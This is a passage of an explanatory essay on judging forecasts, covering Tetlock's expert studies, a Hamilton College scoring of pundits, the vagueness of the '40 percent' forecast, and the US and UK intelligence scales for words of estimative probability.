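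Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue, did better than the experts. But Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that non-experts did worse than the experts. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that people who used his book to justify ignoring experts on Brexit had dangerously misread it.

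Some of the experts also forecast better than others. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many little things. The foxes were the better forecasters. Tetlock found a "perversely inverse relationship" between the marks of good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits, such as the tenacity to win an ideological fight. Producers may book people who are already sure of themselves, so this finding doesn't show that appearing on television makes anyone's judgment worse. In either case, viewers hear from the weaker forecasters.

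### How experts explained their misses

Many experts did not concede that they had been wrong, even when their forecasts were on record as numbers. Tetlock studied their reactions to failed forecasts in the book and in an earlier paper, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Their defenses work best when a forecast lacks one of the parts needed to check it.

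Pundits can more easily claim they were "almost right" when they defined the predicted event loosely. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so a pundit who had predicted a "triumph" for separatism could argue that this was close enough, but one who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could not. The close vote does suggest that secession had been a real possibility, and that a forecast of 2 percent was probably too low. But people tend to accept near misses that support their own theory and dismiss those that threaten it, and few people who predict correctly volunteer that they were almost wrong.

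A pundit can claim to have been "right, but early" only if the prediction had no deadline. When Tetlock was finishing his book in 2004, American forces had not found the weapons of mass destruction that supporters of the Iraq war had predicted. Some supporters said the weapons would still turn up. Others said Saddam Hussein's followers had moved them to Syria. Both defenses depended on the forecast having no agreed rule about where to look or when to stop.

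An expert can excuse a wrong forecast by saying "the conditions were not met" only if the forecast included a condition that nobody defined, such as the Norland columnist's "unless the pension talks make progress". Blaming an unexpected shock, such as a financial crisis, adds a condition after the event. An unconditional forecast of 70 percent should already allow for shocks, since the other 30 percent has to cover everything that might go wrong.

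Some supporters of the war conceded that they had overestimated Saddam's arsenal but called it the right mistake, because underestimating him would have been more dangerous. This may be a good argument for acting on a small risk, but it defends the forecast only if the forecaster never gave a probability. Someone who had put the chance of finding weapons at 40 percent could still have argued for war, but would have had to persuade people that 40 percent was enough.

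Tetlock also found that, after an event had happened, experts routinely recalled giving it a higher probability than they had. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, adds that some became defensive when the researchers showed them the record. Forecasts made in words rather than numbers leave less of a record to check. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) predicts that forecasters will remember "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

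Any of these defenses may be true in a particular case. A well-specified question stops the expert from revising the forecast afterwards, though it can't settle whether the expert's theory of politics is sound.

### Five students and 26 pundits

Tetlock's experts answered questions he had written, so his results measure their judgment more than the way they talk in public. In 2011 five students at Hamilton College tried to score predictions that pundits and politicians had made unprompted. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues picked 25 people at random from a list of 56 widely read columnists and frequent guests on the three main Sunday talk shows, and later added the columnist George Will. For most of the 26, they read up to 20 columns or transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008.

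The students built a dictionary of predictive language and rated each word from 1 (could not happen) to 5 (would certainly happen). "Probably" was a 4, and hedges such as "maybe" were a 3. Two students coded each pundit separately and then agreed on a final list of predictions.

To rank the pundits, the students added a point for each prediction that leaned the right way, subtracted a point for each that leaned the wrong way and gave nothing for a hedge. They divided each pundit's total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores could run from −10 to 10. The economist Paul Krugman came first with 8.2, and the columnist Cal Thomas came last with −8.7.

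The students also tested whether each pundit had done better than a coin flip. In this test they compared the number of correct predictions with *all* predictions, so a hedge counted as a miss. This made a large difference to some people:

| | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Ranking score | Share right, hedges left out | Share right, hedges as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 94% | 88% |
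| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 | 56% | 38% |
| Sam Donaldson (ABC) | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 | 44% | 28% |
| Senator Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 | 33% | 32% |
| Cal Thomas | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 | 7% | 7% |
| All 26 | 229 | 130 | 77 | 2.3 | 64% | 53% |

(The individual tallies add up to 436 predictions, although the college reported 472.)

The students classed Will as significantly worse than a coin flip, even though his unhedged predictions were right more often than wrong. According to their paper, six pundits were significantly better than a coin flip and four were significantly worse. But the college's press release, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, gave the numbers as nine and two. The difference probably comes from how hedges were counted, because rerunning the students' test without the hedged predictions gives nine and two.

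It isn't obvious how to score a hedge. Counting it as a miss penalizes a pundit who says "maybe" about a race that is tied. Leaving it out lets pundits hedge on every hard question and keep a good record on the easy ones. Scoring it as zero, as the ranking does, is a compromise, but it still encourages overstatement. A pundit who thinks an event is 55 percent likely can expect to gain points by predicting it, and stands to gain or lose the same number whether they say "will" or "probably". None of the three methods distinguishes an honest "I can't tell" from a dodge.

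A coin flip is also a poor benchmark because the predictions varied so much in difficulty. The columnist Maureen Dowd, for example, correctly predicted that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq "for a long time". Many predictions were about a single event, the 2008 election. Graham, a close friend of John McCain, repeatedly predicted in different ways that McCain would win, and the study counted each prediction as a separate error. Liberals did better than conservatives, in a period that ended with a Democratic victory. They still did better when the students left out the election predictions, but the students were cautious about extending this result to other years.

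The study's most important limitation is that it could not penalize the vaguest pundits. The students threw out predictions they couldn't test and replaced any pundit who had made fewer than five testable ones. Dowd therefore lost no points for her line that Obama "will never be at his best around Hillary". The students wrote that the former governor Mike Huckabee "talked prolifically", but he made only ten predictions they could use. A pundit who said nothing testable in 16 months would have avoided a negative score like Graham's −3.4 by receiving no score.

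### Confident delivery and vague content

The pundits in the Hamilton sample mostly sounded certain. They said "will" and "won't" far more often than "probably" or "maybe", and they hedged fewer than one in five of their testable predictions. But a confident prediction can still be vague. Dowd's line about Obama contains no hedge, yet it is impossible to check because nobody can say what being "at his best" would look like.

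Punditry can reward both confidence and vagueness because they help pundits at different times. An audience hears a confident tone immediately, and producers can judge it before they book a guest. The outcome comes months later, when most viewers have forgotten the forecast, and vague wording leaves room for argument if someone does remember. Susan Douglas made the same point satirically in *The Progressive* in 1995. Donaldson and colleagues quote her advice to would-be pundits to be good at "vague, content-free assessments" while exuding "total certitude".

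A vivid story can also make a forecast more convincing, even when it makes the forecast less likely to come true. Menand describes a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters and planners. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group judged the chance of a suspension *and* a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. Adding the invasion made a better story, but two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

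This explains how the incentives could work, but it doesn't show how much they affect what any particular pundit says. Later experiments have tested whether vague forecasters escape blame.

### The convenience of a 40 percent chance

Pundits can give a numerical probability and still avoid admitting error. *A 40% Chance* (Elfenbein, 2018) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Peter Tchir, a market strategist, explains the appeal of putting the chance at 40 percent: "you never have to say you were wrong." His example is a 40 percent chance that the Dow Jones index will reach 30,000 by the end of the year. The forecaster can claim to have told everyone it could happen if it does, and never to have called it likely if it doesn't.

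In 2010 the economist Nouriel Roubini, famous for predicting the financial crisis, put the chance of a second recession in the United States at 40 percent, but the recession didn't come. Roubini told the *Journal* that he did not remember the forecast but could not rule out having "committed the sin of the 40% rule", and added that everybody had.

Tchir is right that one outcome can't refute a forecast of 40 percent. But even a single forecast of a 40 percent chance of recession commits the forecaster to more than "a strong possibility" would, because it means a recession will probably not happen. A forecaster who boasts of being right after the recession arrives is therefore claiming too much, and anyone with the quotation can point this out.

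Roubini's number can also be compared with somebody else's. Suppose a rival had given the recession a 10 percent chance, against Roubini's 40 percent. If the recession had happened, it would have been evidence in Roubini's favor by a factor of four. Since it didn't happen, the evidence favors the rival, but only by a factor of 1.5 (90 percent against 60). One case like this should change anyone's mind only slightly.

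A probability also implies a price for a bet. Someone who believes an event has a 40 percent chance of happening should be glad to pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does. A pundit who declines may just dislike gambling, but a listener could fairly ask why. Listeners can also check the pundit's forecasts as a group. If he has announced a 40 percent chance of disaster 50 times and only four disasters have followed, he has probably been overstating the risk.

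So the 40 percent rule works mainly when nobody keeps a record of the forecasts, or when listeners take "40 percent" as a loose warning. Tetlock told the *Journal* that people are often unclear about what percentages mean. He still preferred them to phrases like "distinct possibility", and by then his tournaments, including the Good Judgment Project, had collected large numbers of percentage forecasts.

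### Two forecasts about P versus NP

Forecasts can be hard to score even when the predicted event is mathematical and the forecaster doesn't seem to be evasive. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On 25 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

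One of his reasons was that two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Another was that OpenAI had since proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices, a result Aaronson had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

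On 3 December Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, gave a very different view in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), without mentioning Aaronson. He believes that P ≠ NP, but wrote, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks there are no good approaches. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still thought P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

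Aaronson expects a clear event, a proof that P and NP differ, but his sentence gives no deadline or probability. Everyone will say he was right if a proof appears next spring, and nearly everyone will say he was wrong if there is none by 2060, but in between, people could argue about what "not far" meant. Read literally, the sentence only describes a feeling, and he may well have intended nothing more.

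Fortnow commits himself to more. He says flatly that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, which sets a deadline, though nobody knows the date. A proof tomorrow would show that he was wrong, but nothing can show that he was right while he is alive. It is also slightly unclear whether "a proof" includes a proof that P = NP.

Neither man seems to be evading anything. Both wrote on blogs, where readers expect opinions, and gave their reasons. Fortnow says he would be happy to be wrong. Aaronson has committed himself to a definite claim before. MIT News reports in *P vs. NP* that in 2010 he bet his house that a newly announced proof was mistaken.

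Adding a date would help, but a forecast with only a deadline can count as correct even when the forecaster expected something quite different. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch (2026) recalls his forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture, another well-known problem in the field. In 2006 he predicted a proof by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he predicted one by 2026, which was right. Early in 2026 he predicted a proof by 2046, and it came that same year. He calls himself "right literally but wrong really", because he had expected the proof to take 10 to 20 years, not seven months.

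It is therefore better to ask both men about two dates. Aaronson's view suggests a question with a near deadline:

> Will anyone publish a proof that P ≠ NP before 1 January 2029? A proof counts if the proof-checking program Lean has accepted it by then and three complexity theorists, named in advance, agree that the statement in Lean matches the Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the problem.

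The theorists are there because, as Gasarch warns, Lean can correctly verify a theorem that is not quite the one intended. For Fortnow's view, the deadline moves to a date that stands in for his lifetime. He was born in August 1963, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lance Fortnow*, so he would be 83 at this one:

> Will anyone publish a proof that P ≠ NP before 1 January 2047, under the same rule?

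Each man could answer both questions with a percentage. Fortnow's would presumably be low on both. Aaronson's should be high on the second, but readers can't tell from his post what he would say about the first, because "not far" could mean two years or ten. If, for illustration, Aaronson said 60 percent for 2029 and Fortnow said 2 percent, a proof by then would give Aaronson a Brier score of 0.16 and Fortnow 0.96. Without a proof, Aaronson would score 0.36 and Fortnow almost zero. If Aaronson instead said 10 percent for 2029, the two would disagree mainly about the 2030s and 2040s. Readers can't tell from the posts whether that is the case.

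## Official probability vocabularies since the Iraq estimate, 2002–2026

In October 2002, days before Congress voted on authorizing war, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. Its key judgments, the summary at the front, opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". A reader could not tell from "judge" whether the drafters thought the claim was 60 or 98 percent likely.

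Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that policymakers specifically needed this estimate to state likelihood. Officials already knew what an Iraqi nuclear weapon could do, but they knew much less about the chance that Iraq was building one. Anyone already worried could read "we judge" as near-certainty.

The drafters used "we assess" in the same way elsewhere, for instance about renewed production of nerve agents such as sarin. In other places they dropped the hedge and wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Their forecast that Iraq, "if left unchecked", "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" came closer to being checkable, because it included an event, a deadline and a word of estimative probability. But the United States invaded in March 2003, so the condition no longer held and the forecast could not be tested, even though inspectors later established that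 Iraq had no active nuclear programme.

At the end of the key judgments, the drafters sorted some of their conclusions under high, moderate and low confidence without explaining the labels. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) released under a freedom of information request, lists the Iraq estimate among those with unexplained confidence language. One entry under "low confidence" was "when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction". That is a question, so it is hard to see what the agencies had low confidence in.

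Better wording might have exposed the agencies' disagreement, though it would not have corrected the central mistake about Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence fell short of "a compelling case" for a full nuclear weapons effort, but its objection appeared in a two-paragraph box after 42 paragraphs supporting the main view. If each agency had given odds, readers could have seen how far apart they were.

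### Odds in the older estimates

The Iraq drafters were following an old habit. Friedman and Zeckhauser searched their sample of 379 declassified estimates, written between 1964 and 1994, for numerical probabilities. Even counting betting odds and phrases like "close to even", they found them in only 16 estimates, about 4 percent. In another 70, the drafters described several possible outcomes without indicating, even roughly in words, how likely each was. In 200, more than half, they discussed a single possibility and explained no alternatives.

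People often quote this result in a slightly different form. For example, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) says that 96 percent of *key judgments* lacked a clear numerical equivalent, but the original count was of whole estimates. An estimate with even one number was left out of the 96 percent, so the share of individual judgments without a number was probably higher.

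*The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, a 1990 estimate, is the best of the exceptions. It set out four scenarios for the coming year in a single figure, with two or three lines of explanation and a "rough probability" for each. Readers could judge from the number how seriously to take a collapse, without having to argue about whether it was a "serious" possibility.

A second survey, Kesselman's (2008) *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined the wording of the key judgments in 120 estimates, 20 from each decade since the 1950s. She found that analysts used probability words fairly rarely and not very consistently. The most common estimative word was "will", as in "X will happen". According to Sources and Methods (2008), a blog by her thesis supervisor, it appeared 717 times, about six times per estimate, and its frequency hardly changed over the decades.

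Taken literally, "will" commits the writer to 100 percent. Analysts who study secretive foreign governments can rarely be that sure, so some of those 717 statements were presumably overconfident, and in others the writer presumably meant "probably will". The Iraq estimate made some claims without giving odds and others with too much certainty. A fixed vocabulary can help with either problem if analysts use it where they would otherwise have written "we judge" or "will".

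### The 2004 law and the two scales

In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress created the office of director of national intelligence and required regular checks on whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of Directive 203, which set common analytic standards for the agencies, followed in 2007. It required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the term.

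The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, had meanwhile begun to print a box headed "What We Mean When We Say". In the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, the box placed seven terms along an unnumbered line from "remote" to "almost certainly". As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, an analyst needs a rough probability in mind to place a judgment on such a line. The analyst then gives the reader only the word.

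In January 2015, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, signed a new version of the directive that added a numerical range for each term of likelihood. Analysts who express a likelihood must now choose a term from one of two sets. The table compares the ODNI scale with the one in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The British figures are approximate.

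| American terms | Range (percent) | British terms | Range (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5 | Remote chance | above 0 to 5 |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | 10–20 |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45 | Unlikely | 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50 |
| Likely; probable | 55–80 | Likely; probable | 55–75 |
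| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95 | Highly likely | 80–90 |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | 95 to just under 100 |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, but if analysts round to the nearest five percent, only 50 percent has no term. An analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability. On the American scale, adjacent ranges share endpoints, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

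The United States and Britain share a great deal of intelligence, and the differences between their vocabularies could mislead an ally. An American analyst should call a 42 percent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more like a warning. Sherman Kent wanted to ban phrases like this, which attach an adjective to "possibility", although the British have given theirs a numerical range.

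The British range for "realistic possibility" has changed. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, a 2015 study by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, reproduces an older scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence on which the term covered 25 to 50 percent. "Unlikely" meant 15 to 20 percent on that scale and now means 25 to 35 percent, so anyone comparing old British reports with new ones needs to know which scale each report used.

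Neither current scale seems to have changed since it came out. The amendments to the American directive deal with annual training and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed no replacement in July 2026. The UK government page records no update after 24 March 2025.

It is less clear how closely analysts follow the American scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The article attributes this to the scale having too many categories and proposes four instead of seven. This is one person's memory, and the article also mentions that analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are on the scale. The complaint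 may be that analysts choose these words without checking the ranges. If so, the reports use the directive's wording, but a reader who converts "likely" into 55 to 80 percent is still guessing at what the analyst meant.

### Confidence in place of odds

Analysts can also avoid the scale by stating how confident they are and leaving out the likelihood. The 2007 Iran estimate opens by judging "with high confidence" that Tehran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The estimate's front matter distinguishes likelihood from confidence, but Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the drafters used "confidence" 19 times in the key judgments to convey how likely something was to be true. The drafters never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same claim.

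The drafters mostly reserved "probably" for the future and "confidence" for judgments about the past. Assigning a probability to the past can feel strange, but a president deciding what to do about Iran still needs one. "High confidence" that the programme had stopped might have meant 80 percent or 99 percent, and at 80 percent there was one chance in five that it was still running.

Intelligence officials confused confidence with likelihood even before the Iran estimate. The university's paper describes a "Confidence Level Table" that an intelligence committee drew up in 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons. Despite its name, the table matched likelihood words to ranges of probability. After 2007 most agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on how to choose between them. They all gave most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number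 of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most reports seem to have been rated "moderate".

After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of national estimates and the president's daily briefing in 2013 to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 directive extended this rule to all analysts, banning them from combining the two in one sentence. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence at the end of 2018.

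A harder question is whether probability and confidence can vary independently. The university's paper calls it nonsense to say that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow and then add, "We have low confidence in this judgment". Suppose an analyst puts the chance of invasion at 97 percent. If her beliefs are consistent, the estimates she expects to hold after seeing new evidence must average 97 percent, so she can give at most a 6 percent chance that her estimate will fall to 50 percent or below. An analyst whose estimate is near either end of the scale can't consistently think that new evidence is likely to change it much.

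Yet Michael Hayden came close to that combination with his judgment about the Syrian reactor, which he labeled low-confidence but did not really doubt. He used the label to report that pieces of evidence were missing. This was worth telling the president, but a sentence about the missing pieces would have been clearer. British analysts must now explain, with each confidence rating of high, moderate or low, where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

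In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published an assessment of Russian interference in the American election. They printed the 2015 likelihood scale in an annex but stated their main conclusions as levels of confidence. All three had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that he had aspired to help Donald Trump win, while the NSA had moderate confidence. By the annex's definitions, that split was about the quality of the evidence, so readers could not tell whether all three agencies put the odds at, say, 85 percent or the NSA put them at 60.

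People were still disputing that assessment eight years later. WBHM's *Trump’s spy chief claims the Obama administration ‘manufactured’ intel on Russia* reports that a CIA review urged stricter compliance with the agency's standards but called the conclusions "defensible". Stating the odds would have given both sides a definite claim to argue about, though it would hardly have ended the dispute.

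The CIA mixed the two scales again in January 2025, when a spokesperson said the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely" than a natural one. If those are the only two possibilities, "more likely" could mean any probability above 50 percent. A casual reader could also think "low confidence" meant that the CIA doubted its conclusion, when it referred to the state of the evidence. The directive's ban applies to analytic reports, not to the press statement that the public saw.

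The agencies used a term from the scale for "Havana syndrome", the unexplained illnesses that American diplomats and spies have reported since 2016. *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments*, by Ingber, says they essentially found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, which means 5 to 20 percent on the American scale. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, revoked two assessments on the subject in June 2026. According to a memo from her office, quoted by KEYT, the faults included leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative analysis and relying on a flawed medical study.

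None of those complaints was about the meaning of "very unlikely". The two sides could disagree about the evidence because they knew roughly what the agencies had claimed. The term does protect the agencies somewhat, because if a foreign weapon were discovered, they could fairly reply that they had left open a chance of up to one in five. But critics can dispute 5 to 20 percent with a figure of their own, which they could not do with "moderate confidence".

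### Whether readers follow the scale

A scale is useful only if readers understand the words as the writers do. In Kent's time, the CIA's journal published Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on the rest. In a better-known experiment from the 1970s, researchers repeatedly gave 23 NATO officers the same sentence, changing only the probability phrase, and asked what percentage they would attach to each phrase in an intelligence report. The officers agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other phrases.

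Those people had no scale in front of them. Researchers have tested whether printing one helps, most thoroughly with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90 percent, "likely" as above 66, "unlikely" as below 33 and "very unlikely" as below 10. In a large international survey, people read eight sentences from one of its reports, with these definitions available, and wrote down what they thought each phrase meant in its sentence.

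Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that only 27 percent of the best guesses in the British sample, and 25 percent in the Australian one, fell within the panel's official ranges. Each sample had about 160 to 220 people. The typical mistake was to read the strong phrases as weaker than the panel intended, such as taking "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent.

Ho and colleagues then built a scale from the way people already use the words. In their more successful method, respondents rated how well each probability fit a phrase. For "unlikely", 25 percent might fit perfectly, 40 percent partly and 70 percent not at all. The researchers averaged the answers to get a curve for each phrase and put the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. They drew the boundaries from American answers and tested them on the British and Australian ones. The match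 rose to 50 percent in Britain and 45 percent in Australia.

This is a real improvement, but part of it comes from widening the ranges at the ends. "Very likely" now starts at 75 percent instead of 90, and a wider range is easier to match. The new scale also starts "likely" at 40 percent, because the curves for "unlikely" and "likely" cross there when readers have only four phrases to choose from. A writer who followed the scale could call something "likely" while thinking it probably wouldn't happen.

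The same researchers repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, deriving a scale from 34 Canadians on a training course and testing it on 27 British analysts. The new scale matched 79 percent of the British judgments on average, against 53 percent for the official American scale and 56 percent for the British one then in use. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

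Analysts' interpretations differed most from the official scales at the extremes. A "remote chance" is at most 5 percent on the American scale, but the figure the British analysts thought fit the phrase best averaged 17 percent, and the Canadians' averaged 23. "Almost certainly" officially starts at 95 percent, but the British average was 89 and the Canadian average was 84. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because answers can't go below 0 or above 100, so stray answers pull the averages toward the middle. Still, the Canadian analysts treated "almost certainly" and "very likely" as practically the same.

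Merging those terms, as a purely intuitive scale would, would be risky because decision-makers often care most about differences between small probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of terrorists seizing a nuclear weapon in Pakistan. Even the official term "remote" could mean one chance in a hundred or, if a writer ignores the scale's floor of 1 percent, one in a million, and a government should respond to these very differently. Cold War estimates repeatedly called a Soviet attack on NATO or the United States unlikely, but gave readers little help in deciding whether that meant 1 percent a year or 0.01 percent. A scale of seven phrases cannot express such distinctions, however well people understand the phrases.

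Putting the numbers in the sentence works better than redefining the words. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 924 people, using the American directive's terms. Some participants saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Others could click through to the full table or hover over the word to see its range, and a control group had no guide. With the brackets, 66 percent of interpretations matched the directive, compared with 32 percent in the control group. Neither the table nor the hover text helped much. An annex like the one in the 2017 assessment most resembles the table, so it probably helps little too.

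Even with the range printed beside the word, about a third of readers' interpretations did not match it. Some readers may have thought the writer was being too cautious or too bold and adjusted the figure accordingly. Numbers in the text define what a forecast means, but readers can still disbelieve it.

### "More rigor than we intend"

In 2007 the National Intelligence Council told readers of its estimates that it left out precise numerical ratings because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". The UK government gives much the same reason today. Most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent could make them look more precise than they are.

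This is a prediction about how readers behave, and it could be wrong. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more troops to Afghanistan and told President Obama that the plan carried "acceptable risk". Friedman and colleagues ask what would have happened if he had written "35 percent chance" of success. The number might have made the plan look scientific. It might also have reminded the president that the plan would probably fail.

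They tested the idea on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 members of the public recruited online. Participants read fictional proposals, such as a hostage rescue in Syria or a drone strike in Yemen, with the chances given in either words or numbers. They then rated how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. Numbers made people less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information, whereas an illusion of rigor should have made them readier to act or less interested in learning more.

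A second experiment gave the agencies a better argument. When participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident than using words, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate participants. So the problem with numbers may be their effect on writers rather than readers. That isn't enough reason to go back to words, because an overconfident analyst who writes "almost certainly" also misleads people, and is harder to catch and correct. But an agency that adopted numbers without training its analysts could well make its estimates worse.

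Fictional vignettes differ greatly from real decisions, and the best-documented real case is the hunt for Osama bin Laden. By the spring of 2011 the CIA had traced one of his couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had identified bin Laden inside. Obama's advisers gave him numerical odds that bin Laden was there. The lowest were around 30 or 40 percent, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said about 60, and the leader of the team that had followed the trail said 95.

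Obama did not find this helpful. He told his advisers that it was a coin flip, and he later told the journalist Mark Bowden that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". His complaint does not support the agencies' worry that a number would seem too solid, because he trusted these numbers too little, if anything. He had heard several that disagreed, and he set them all aside in favour of 50 percent.

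In their 2013 paper on the episode, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have combined his advisers' estimates. The advisers had all seen much the same evidence. If their figures had been 30, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, and Obama had no reason to trust one more than another, the simple average would have been 61 percent. A wide spread of opinion doesn't by itself reduce the probability to 50 percent. The spread would matter if it suggested that more intelligence could soon settle the question, and the advisers could have told him that in a separate statement of confidence.

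The advisers' reasons for differing were more useful than their figures alone. Morell told the president that the counterterrorism officers had had years of success against al-Qaeda and trusted their own judgment, while he and others who gave lower probabilities had lived through the Iraq estimate. Morell thought the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons in 2002 had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in Abbottabad.

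Words from the later official scale would have shown the same split, since 30 percent is "unlikely" and 95 percent is "almost certain". But a committee drafting a single estimate would have been under pressure to settle on one phrase, perhaps "probably". That would have confused Obama less, just as "serious possibility" had seemed clear in 1951 until somebody asked what it meant. Obama knew about the disagreement among his advisers when he ordered the raid, but a single phrase might have hidden the extent of it from him.

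## Scoring verbal forecasts after the fact, 2012–2019

No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, so the agencies' warning of a "serious possibility" has a Brier score of 0.04 if a reader takes the phrase to mean 20 percent and 0.64 if a reader takes it to mean 80 percent. The difference comes entirely from how readers interpret the phrase.

Averaging the two readings gives 50 percent, which scores 0.25. But the two readers' own scores average 0.34. The missing 0.09 is the variance of the readings, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, and the same relation holds for any group of readers:

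average of the readers' scores = score of the average reading + variance of the readings

A president reads an estimate alone, so the 0.34 is a better guide to how much he loses through vague wording. Averaging readers' interpretations also can't recover what the writers meant. If every reader reads a phrase as weaker than the writers intended, the average will be too low however many readers there are.

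### Inferred probabilities

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Paul Lehner and three colleagues tried to score published forecasts as written, whereas Tetlock wrote his own questions. One source of these forecasts was a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's stability.

They began by extracting events from the text. For example, they turned the estimate's statement that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for exiled Iraqi Baathists into a forecast that Syria will do so between January 2007 and June 2009. They kept the original wording even when it was vague, and they left out conditional forecasts.

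Next, several readers with backgrounds in fields such as intelligence and policy studied the document and wrote down the probability it implied for each event, setting aside their own opinions. The researchers averaged these probabilities.

Other people then researched what had happened. These raters saw the list of events but not the document or the probabilities, so they didn't know what the authors had expected. They could answer that an event had occurred, that it had not, or that they didn't know. The researchers accepted one rater's verdict if no other rater contradicted it. They then scored the forecasts by absolute error, the distance between the average reading and the outcome.

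| Event | Readers' figures (percent) | Raters' verdicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria will do too little to stop foreign jihadists entering Iraq | 90, 95, 70 | Yes; yes | 0.15 |
| Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 90, 90, 85 | Yes; don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80, 85, no answer | No; don't know | 0.83 |
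| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70, 30, 50 | Yes; no | None |

The large error in the third row depends on one rater's opinion of what counts as a "major driver". The Turkish forecast has a different problem. The estimate said only that Turkey was "determined" to eliminate the safe haven, not that it would succeed. The researchers had credited the authors with a forecast they may not have intended.

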